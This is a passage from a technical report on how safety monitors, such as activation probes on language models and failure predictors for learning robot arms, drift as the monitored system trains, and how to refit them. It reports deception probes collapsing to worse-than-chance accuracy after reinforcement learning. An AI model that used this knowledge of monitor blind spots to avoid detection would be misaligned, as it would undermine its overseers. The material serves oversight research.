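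Realignment does not reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the matrix on three groups of nine updates. With the first, which allows any linear transformation but discourages large weights, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the second, which allows only rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13. A small error in the matrix can shift scores that lie near the threshold while barely changing the ranking. A developer who realigns the activations should therefore measure the false-positive rate afterward and reset the threshold if necessary.

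### Describing each activation by its neighbours

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run a few hundred example texts, called anchors, through every model. The monitor represents a new text by the angles between the text's activations and those of each anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 angles as input, however many activations the model has. Each new model needs one pass over the anchors, but no labels and no fitted matrix.

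Anchors completely remove drift that rotates or rescales all points together, but not drift that shifts them all, which was a large part of the damage that Shire and Kim found. Suppose an anchor lies at (1, 0) and a text at (1, 1), so the angle between them, measured from (0, 0), is 45°. Rotating both points together or doubling all coordinates leaves the angle at 45°. Adding 1 to the first coordinate of both moves them to (2, 0) and (2, 1), which reduces the angle to about 27°.

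Bakker and Louizos mostly tested probes moved between separately trained models from different families, which is harder than moving a probe to an updated version of the same model. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would still score about 0.84 or better. Results varied by task. On one set of unsafe conversations, AUROC was 0.949 on the probe's own model and 0.864 on another, even after a procedure selected the most transferable probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to an average of 0.725.

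Transfer sometimes failed even though a new probe could easily detect the same property in the new model. Both models evidently held the information but arranged it differently around the anchors. Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary ones when a single model was updated. Their main measure, AUROC, doesn't test any particular threshold, so a developer would still have to check the one the monitor uses.

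### One model through its post-training

Most of the updates discussed so far are jumps between published versions, but a monitor fitted early and then frozen has to keep working through a series of changes within one training run. The Allen Institute for AI makes this easier to study by publishing unfinished checkpoints of OLMo, its family of open language models, as well as the finished ones. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim tested each of these steps for OLMo-2, fitting a new probe at the start of each one.

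| Step | False-positive rate compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | 1.05 times | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Preference tuning to final model | 1.06 times | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

Nearly all the decline in the probe's performance came at the first step, from the base model to its successor. The change in prompt format may have caused part of it, because the base model was given plain text and its successor was given the same prompts marked up as a chat. But in a separate test, Shire and Kim applied one probe fitted to the base model directly to the final model, using plain text for both, and the false-positive rate still tripled.

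Two studies follow probes through the same stages of OLMo-3, the next generation. Both are anonymous submissions still under review in autumn 2026, so their findings are provisional. Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift*, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares frozen probes with new ones fitted at each stage of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and new probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realigning the frozen probes closed much of the gap, but sometimes worked less well than leaving them unchanged.

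The other submission, *The Base Case*, is under review at ACL Rolling Review and comes closest to a full table of training checkpoint against test checkpoint. The researchers fitted probes to the base model and each later checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then tested every probe on the other checkpoints. The rankings held but the thresholds drifted, though less when the model being updated had already been through post-training. The researchers also conclude that probes from the base model withstand later training best. If this holds up in review, an earlier checkpoint isn't always a worse place to fit a probe, although the base model is early only relative to the finished assistant.

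*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also points to supervised fine-tuning as the stage where the main change occurs. It used new probes to test whether OLMo-2-7B's activations held information from earlier in the model's context. The probes' accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In an OLMo-3 model, the accuracy of such probes showed no clear trend over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, even as the model got worse at recalling the information.

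Reinforcement learning also seems to have changed the activations very little in the models that Tsatsos examined. In a preliminary run, the activations before and after it differed by an angle of only about 1°, so Tsatsos excluded those models as too easy a test. This would be encouraging for monitors of agents that learn from rewards, but probes can fail after reinforcement learning. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post, describes an experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI that used ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, without any penalty from a probe. Afterwards, the AUROC of deception probes on other tasks had fallen from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

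Drift can also happen quickly. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on three sets of conversations and tested the frozen probe after 25, 100 and 400 steps. Each time, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target at 25 steps. Fine-tuning on data about safety also did five to seven times as much damage as fine-tuning on general instructions. They did only one training run per dataset, but the results suggest that developers can't assume a monitor is still reliable just because the model has trained only briefly since the last check.

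### Probes from half-trained models

Nearly all of these probes came from models that could already write fluently. Even a base model has finished the longest part of its training, whereas the controller that supplies an early monitor's data may have barely started. In an exploratory forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace examined that earlier period using 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. They tested directions from several stages as probes on all the checkpoints.

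Probe directions fitted at 1,000 and 10,000 steps worked well for the rest of pre-training but much worse once the model had become a chat assistant. Directions fitted from about 80,000 steps onwards worked on both the later base models and the chat models. The first stage of pre-training lasted at least 900,000 steps, so a probe fitted less than a tenth of the way through it could still work on the chat models.

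But the test may have been too easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different vocabularies, and even the network with random weights separated them with an AUROC of about 0.9. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC for the early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. They did not repeat the comparison between checkpoints with the reworded prompts. The direction from the random network even improved on later checkpoints, presumably because it responded to words that the trained model separated more clearly. Differences in vocabulary may also partly explain the good transfer from 80,000 steps.

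The researchers also added the directions to the finished chat model's activations to test whether this changed its behaviour. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the model produce nonsense or did not affect its refusals in the expected way. With directions from about 100,000 steps onward, adding small amounts changed how often the model refused in the expected way. This is better evidence that the later directions captured something the model uses.

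The activations also shrank in scale. Their spread fell by several orders of magnitude over training, most sharply in the early and middle part of pre-training. In the two-dimensional example, halving the scale was enough to cut detection from 75% to 5%. Maruyama and Pace measured ranking, not alarms, but a threshold set in the first few thousand steps would almost certainly be useless later, even if the ranking held.

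A half-trained model may also hold less of the information that a probe needs. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes to OLMo-3 checkpoints to detect whether statements were true, using a million labels for each. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training and 0.111 in the finished base model. Each probe was tested on the checkpoint it was fitted to, so drift can't explain the early errors, and neither realignment nor a new threshold would remove them.

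For a probe on the glass-stacking arm, even successful realignment would recover only what the arm's activations meant on day two, when a tilted glass usually fell.

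## How should the monitor be updated as the controller improves?

Developers can often repair a language-model probe by using stored prompts to reset its threshold or realign the activations. A failure predictor for the glass-stacking arm also needs new attempts by the current arm, because older attempts can't show how often a tilted glass now falls. Its developers therefore have to repeat part of the original data collection whenever the arm has changed substantially.

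### The update loop

One round of updating the arm's monitor could go like this:

1. **Test the old monitor on the new checkpoint.** The arm practises under its old restrictions, for example with plastic cups. Every attempt runs to the end, and the developers record the monitor's scores and the outcome.
2. **Collect fresh outcomes.** If the test produced too few failures, the arm makes more attempts. The developers divide these into one set for training, one for the threshold and one for a final test.
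3. **Refit the monitor** on the training set, with or without older data.
4. **Reset the threshold** using successful attempts from the second set.
5. **Compare the old and new monitors** on the third set and keep the better one.
6. **Give the controller a little more freedom**, such as real glasses or a higher speed, and return to step 1.

Refitting changes all the scores, so the threshold is set after the refit. The arm is given extra freedom last because that freedom takes it into situations that none of the tests covered.

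*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, similarly distinguishes accepting an update from releasing it. Accepting an update makes it the starting point for further training. Releasing it permits the robot to operate under stated conditions, and requires checking the controller, monitor and backup together. The survey also warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety. The reason for raising the threshold in step 4 should therefore be that harmless attempts now score higher, not that people are tired of the alarms.

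Risk also accumulates over the rounds. If the chance of an accident in round *k* is at most δₖ, the chance of at least one accident across all rounds is at most the sum of the δₖ. Thirty rounds with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of up to 30%. To keep the total below 5%, the developers would have to keep the risk in each round below about 1 in 600.

### How quickly unchanged detectors fall behind

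*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when developers don't update the monitor. The researchers tested robot controllers on three sets of simulated tasks: long household chores, two-armed work at a table, and kitchen tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, sorted a sample of each controller's failures into recurring types. For each type, it wrote a program that recognises the failure from the simulator's record of where everything was. The researchers then fine-tuned the controllers on demonstrations of how to avoid or correct these failures, and applied the old programs to the improved controllers.

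| Tasks | Controller's success rate, before and after | Failures identified before | After, old programs | After, revised programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 23% → 29% | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| Two-armed table work | 79% → 90% | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| Kitchen tasks | 79% → 88% | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The household controller's success rate rose by only six percentage points, yet its old detectors' performance dropped the most. A monitor can therefore be out of date even when the success rate has changed little. In one chore, the robot had to put a sausage into a jar. Once it could take the jar out of the cupboard more reliably, it more often reached the later steps of opening the jar and fetching the sausage, where it failed in new ways.

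GPT-6 Astra revised the programs after seeing some of the same failures, so the last column probably makes them look slightly better than they are. Separate test attempts at the table tasks show a smaller recovery. The programs could not explain 10% of the original controller's failures and 40% of the improved controller's. After both the controller and the programs changed again in a second round, the programs could not explain 23% of failures.

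These programs have an easier task than a safety monitor because they examine completed attempts that failed, and the simulator gives them exact positions. The results don't measure false alarms or how early a warning would come, but they cover the same controllers through further training, with both unchanged and revised detectors.

### Fewer failures in each round

As the controller improves, each round produces fewer failures. Qi and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each household chore but 200 at each of the other tasks, because the controllers for those tasks failed less often.

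Even testing the monitor becomes slow as failures become rarer. Suppose the arm's developers want to be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures. A monitor that catches exactly 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* failures in a row, which drops below 5% at *n* = 29, so the developers need to see the monitor catch 29 failures without a miss. On day two, when four in five attempts fail, this takes about 36 attempts, or a little over an hour at two minutes each. When one attempt in a hundred fails, it takes about 2,900 attempts, or four days. If the monitor misses a failure, they need even more attempts.

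As the controller improves, successes become more common and failures become rarer. The monitor's threshold depends on successes, so developers can keep the false-positive rate under control in every round. But with fewer failures to test on, they know less and less about how many the monitor misses.

A simulator can produce additional examples from each failure. Qi and colleagues restored the moment at which a robot had failed, moved the robot or the objects slightly, and used the altered scenes as new examples. For one household chore, this cut the simulation time from 147 to 36 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). They used the examples to train the controller, but monitor developers could run the current controller from the same altered scenes and record whether it fails.

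### Updating after every attempt: FIRE

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, retrained a failure predictor after every attempt while a simulated robot arm was learning. The arm had to push a block in one task and pick up and place objects in two others. The arm first learned from 15 or 50 human demonstrations, depending on the task, and made about 125 attempts without the predictor. After that, the predictor stopped the arm whenever it predicted a failure. A person then either let the arm continue or took over, and the arm learned from the corrections.

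The predictor learns to distinguish the person's actions from the arm's, so it needs no failure labels. Let *e* be how common a certain action in a certain situation is in the person's data, and *c* how common it is in the arm's data. If the predictor trains on equal amounts of both, its ideal score is

score = *e*/(*e* + *c*).

An action gets a score of 0.75 if it makes up 3% of the person's data and 1% of the arm's. A score below 0.5 means the action is more typical of the arm than of the person. The alarm goes off after β consecutive scores below 0.5. β starts at 20 steps (two seconds). Each false alarm raises it by 1, and each failure the person has to catch lowers it by 3.

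Ablett and colleagues saved copies of the arm's controller 20%, 50% and 70% of the way through the process and ran each one for 200 uninterrupted attempts. The predictor usually did better than chance, but it didn't consistently improve with more data. In some cases, measuring how much ten separately trained controllers disagreed about the next action was simpler and worked better.

One possible reason for the lack of improvement follows from the formula. As the arm learns to act like the person, *e* and *c* become more alike, and the scores move towards 0.5, where they no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. The arm's data also include its successful actions, so the predictor learns to give some harmless behaviour a low score. Ablett and colleagues did not test this explanation or compare the predictor with a frozen early copy, which might have done even worse.

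The warnings could also come late. In the hardest task, β had to be about 50 steps before the predictions were right more than half the time. An attempt lasted at most 80 steps (eight seconds), so the first alarm could come only after about five seconds.

### Retraining between rounds

Most later systems let the robot work for a while, then retrain the controller and the monitor together. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced a system called Sirius, in which a person watched the robot and took over when necessary. The robot learned from these interventions before the next round of work. Sirius had no automatic failure detection, so the person had to watch all the time.

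Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, added automatic detection in a successor called Sirius-Fleet. A person still watches the whole first round, because there is no monitor yet. In later rounds, the person watches only when the monitor asks for help. The monitor uses a network that predicts upcoming camera images. This network stays fixed, while two smaller parts change after each round:

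- A failure classifier learns from the moments just before a person took over. It trains further on the latest round only.
- A novelty detector measures how far the predicted scene is from familiar ones. It uses data from every round, so the range of familiar scenes grows.

The novelty threshold also loosens for tasks in which people intervene less. Over three rounds of 100 attempts per task, the robot's success rate without human help rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and by 45% on 10 real ones. With human help, the system succeeded more than 95% of the time.

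Tying the threshold to interventions could make a monitor that misses many failures miss even more. After the first round, a person watches only when the monitor has raised an alarm, so missed failures lead to few interventions. The rule then loosens the threshold further. The high overall success rate suggests that this did not happen in the experiments. Developers could guard against it by having a person watch a random sample of the attempts that raised no alarm.

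Liu and colleagues compared Sirius-Fleet's monitor with three others, but not with a frozen copy of itself, so the benefit of updating it remains unclear. *ARMADA* (2025), another system of this kind, reports that its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more help at the start, and the intervention rate measures people's workload, not the monitor's accuracy.

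### A value function as a failure predictor

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a robot controller from the company Physical Intelligence that improves through practice at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A second network, the value function, takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how well the attempt will end. It learns from these rewards:

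- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −*C* for the last step of a failed attempt, where *C* is a large number
- −1 for every other step.

The value of a situation is the average total reward from there on. If about *n* steps remain and the chance of failure is *p*, it is roughly

value = −*n* − *p* × *C*.

Amin and colleagues state that the value function can detect failures, and they show examples in which its output falls when the robot makes a mistake. But a low value can also mean that the robot has many steps left. With *C* = 1,000, a situation with 50 steps left and a 10% chance of failure has a value of −150, the same as a situation with 150 steps left and no chance of failure. The network predicts a range of possible outcomes as well as the average, so a developer could separate risk from slowness by using only the probability it gives to the worst outcomes.

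After each round, Amin and colleagues retrain the value function on all the data collected so far for the task. They start from the pre-trained network each time, rather than the previous round's version, because they found this helps avoid drift. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This shows that the value function is accurate enough to improve the controller, but a safety monitor needs greater accuracy. The controller uses the value function only to learn which recorded actions were better than expected. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, also doesn't use the value function while the robot is working.

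Training on all past data also makes the value function average over old and new controllers. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of tilted glasses from day two, when 80% fell, and day thirty, when 10% fell. The value function then predicts a 45% risk, which was not the arm's true risk on either day.

### Refitting only the last layer

After initial training, Jadhav and colleagues update only the last layer of their monitor, and they do so after every attempt. The monitor is a small network that takes the controller's internal activations as input. Its fixed hidden layers turn each moment of an attempt into a list *z* of 130 numbers, one of which is the share of the time limit that has passed. The last layer consists of 130 weights, θ, and the risk score is θ · *z*.

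After each attempt, the computer chooses the θ that minimises

Σ *w* × (average of (*y* − θ · *z*)² over the attempt) + *a* × |θ − θ₀|².

The sum covers all attempts since deployment. *y* is 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a successful one. Each attempt's weight *w* starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.1% with each later attempt, so it halves after about 700 attempts. θ₀ is the original last layer, and *a* determines how strongly the new layer is pulled towards it. Another very small term keeps the calculation stable. Averaging within each attempt prevents long attempts, which are often failures, from counting for more.

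The arm's tilted glass shows what *a* does. Suppose that *z* contains only the number 1, that old attempts don't lose weight, and that every attempt includes a tilted glass. Minimising the expression then gives

θ = (number of failures + *a* × θ₀)/(number of attempts + *a*).

The original score therefore counts like *a* imaginary attempts. If θ₀ is 0.8 and the arm now fails one time in ten, the score changes like this:

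| New attempts | Failures | Score with *a* = 10 | Score with *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 990 | 99 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A small *a* lets the monitor adapt quickly, but also lets a few lucky or unlucky attempts skew it. Jadhav and colleagues set *a* to 10 or 100, depending on the test.

The computer doesn't have to store old attempts, because the formula can be calculated from running totals. On one core of a small robot computer, updating the monitor took about 4 milliseconds per attempt, and scoring took about 2 milliseconds each time the controller planned its next movements.

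### A threshold that moves only after successes

An alarm can be false only if the attempt would have succeeded, so Jadhav and colleagues adjust the threshold only after successful attempts. With a target false-positive rate of 10%, they raise the threshold by 0.045 if a successful attempt set off an alarm and lower it by 0.005 if it did not. These changes cancel out on average when one in ten successful attempts sets off an alarm.

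This rule limits the total number of false alarms even while the controller and the scores are changing. After *N* successes with *F* false alarms, the threshold has moved by

0.045 × *F* − 0.005 × (*N* − *F*) = 0.05 × (*F* − 0.1 × *N*).

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 never causes an alarm, and the next success lowers it. A threshold below 0 always causes an alarm, so the next success raises it. The threshold therefore stays between −0.005 and 1.045, and its net change is never more than 1.05. Dividing by 0.05 shows that *F* is always within 21 of a tenth of *N*. After 1,000 successes, for example, there have been between 79 and 121 false alarms.

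Unlike the bounds for a fixed threshold, this bound doesn't require new attempts to come from the same source as the old ones. It is loose at first, allowing up to 31 false alarms in the first 100 successes. It also applies only to the period as a whole, so false alarms can still come in bursts, and it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any failures.

Moving the threshold after every attempt would make the monitor miss many failures when the controller fails often. If 50 of 100 attempts fail and the rule aims for alarms in 10% of all attempts, the monitor can catch at most 10 of the 50 failures. In one simulated test suite, the monitor caught only 29% of failures when the threshold moved after every attempt, compared with 94% when it moved only after successes. The success-only rule kept false alarms between 8% and 9% across the simulated suites, but the rate rose to between 19% and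 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

### Results on recorded robot runs

Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on the 434 recorded runs in which their frozen monitor had done poorly. Each test began with 15 runs of one task and later switched to another, with no signal to the monitor. Averaged over the four robot models, the AUROC after the switch was 0.536 for the frozen monitor and 0.656 for the refitted one. A full reset, which was given the exact time of the switch and trained a new monitor on the new task's runs, reached 0.613. Retraining every 20 runs on all past runs reached 0.625. They had planned the comparison with the frozen monitor in advance for three of the four models, but added the other two comparisons after seeing the main results.

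The refitted monitor took time to improve on the frozen one. In the first ten runs after the switch, both monitors had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the refitted monitor's AUROC was 0.71 and the frozen monitor's was 0.51. If a controller changed substantially every ten attempts, a monitor refitted this way would always be out of date.

Updating also made the monitor worse when nothing had changed. On further runs of the first task, the refitted monitor's AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one. The few new outcomes carried little information and added noise. This is a good reason to compare the old and new monitors before switching to the new one.

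These tests differ from a training run. The task changed along with the controller in 38 of the 40 switches. The other two were between versions of one controller for the same task, but the published average combines them with four ordinary switches. The researchers also replayed recorded camera images through each controller to recover its activations, and no robot responded to an alarm. With only five runs to set the threshold, they could not test the false-positive rate on real robots.

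In simulation, refitting the monitor raised its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test suites and made no clear difference on the fifth. These tests changed the lighting, objects, camera or robot hardware but kept the controller the same.

### Choosing how to update

The methods differ in how many new labels they need, what they forget and how long an update takes:

| Method | New labels needed | What it forgets | Time per update |
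|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | Nothing | None |
| Full reset | Enough successes and failures to train a new monitor | Everything before the change | One full training run |
| Retrain on all data | Enough to outweigh the old labels | Nothing, but old outcomes can dominate | Up to 14 seconds in the tests by Jadhav and colleagues, and growing |
| Refit the last layer | About 10 to 20 attempts in the tests on recorded runs | Old outcomes fade slowly, and the hidden layers stay the same | About 4 milliseconds |

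Refitting the last layer looks best when labels are scarce, but it can only recombine the features that the hidden layers already compute. If those layers learned on day two to ignore the height of the tower, no choice of final weights can make the monitor respond to it, and the developers would have to retrain the whole network. They could do this occasionally, for example when the refitted monitor fails its test, and refit the last layer in between.

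Retraining the monitor on all past outcomes can make it worse than leaving it frozen. On two simulated suites, the retrained monitor had an AUROC of 0.66 and 0.67, compared with 0.71 and 0.72 for the frozen monitor and 0.75 on both for the refitted last layer. Resetting also requires a signal that something has changed. An automatic test for this reacted a median of 17 attempts late in one suite, and on recorded runs it fired after the switches for only one of the four robot models. Developers who train their own controller have an advantage because they know when they load a new checkpoint.

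Any method that learns from outcomes also needs those outcomes to be correct and complete. On the recorded runs, reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the refitted monitor's AUROC by 0.036, and removing half of them lowered it by 0.060. A blocker removes a label whenever it stops an attempt, because the attempt's outcome is then never observed.

### When to keep early failures

A competent arm may supply only one or two failures per round, so discarding the 160 failures from day two would leave almost none for training the monitor. The monitor could also lose its ability to detect dangers that have become rare. Sirius-Fleet continues training its failure classifier on only the latest round, so the classifier gets no further training on failures that didn't occur in that round.

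The simulations by Jadhav and colleagues support keeping old outcomes. Their monitor did just as well when old attempts kept their full weight, and resetting its last layer to its original state at each change lowered the AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.09. But the controller in those simulations never learned, so its old outcomes went out of date less than a learning controller's would. On the recorded runs, where the controller changed, the same reset lowered the AUROC by 0.03.

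Early failures remain correct examples if the label describes a broken rule or a failure of a fixed backup, but they can mislead if it describes what the controller went on to do. In the mixed data from day two and day thirty, the tilted glass had a predicted risk of 45%, although its true risk is now 10%. Suppose an unsteady fifth glass, which appears almost only in the later data, falls 30% of the time. The monitor then ranks the tilted glass as more dangerous than the fifth, even though it is safer.

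Giving each day-two attempt a tenth of the weight would lower the tilted glass's predicted risk to 16% and restore the right order. The developers could also give the monitor the checkpoint number as an input, as Uesato and colleagues did. Or they could use the early data only for the hidden layers and fit the last layer to recent outcomes.

The best use of an early failure may be to recreate the situation that led to it. The developers can put a glass in the same tilted position, let the current arm continue from there and record a new label. This should produce failures faster than ordinary practice, since Xu and colleagues' final agents failed much more often in situations where an earlier version had failed. Because these attempts contain far more danger than normal operation, they can help teach the monitor to rank situations by risk, but the threshold and the estimate of the arm's overall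 failure rate still have to come from ordinary attempts.
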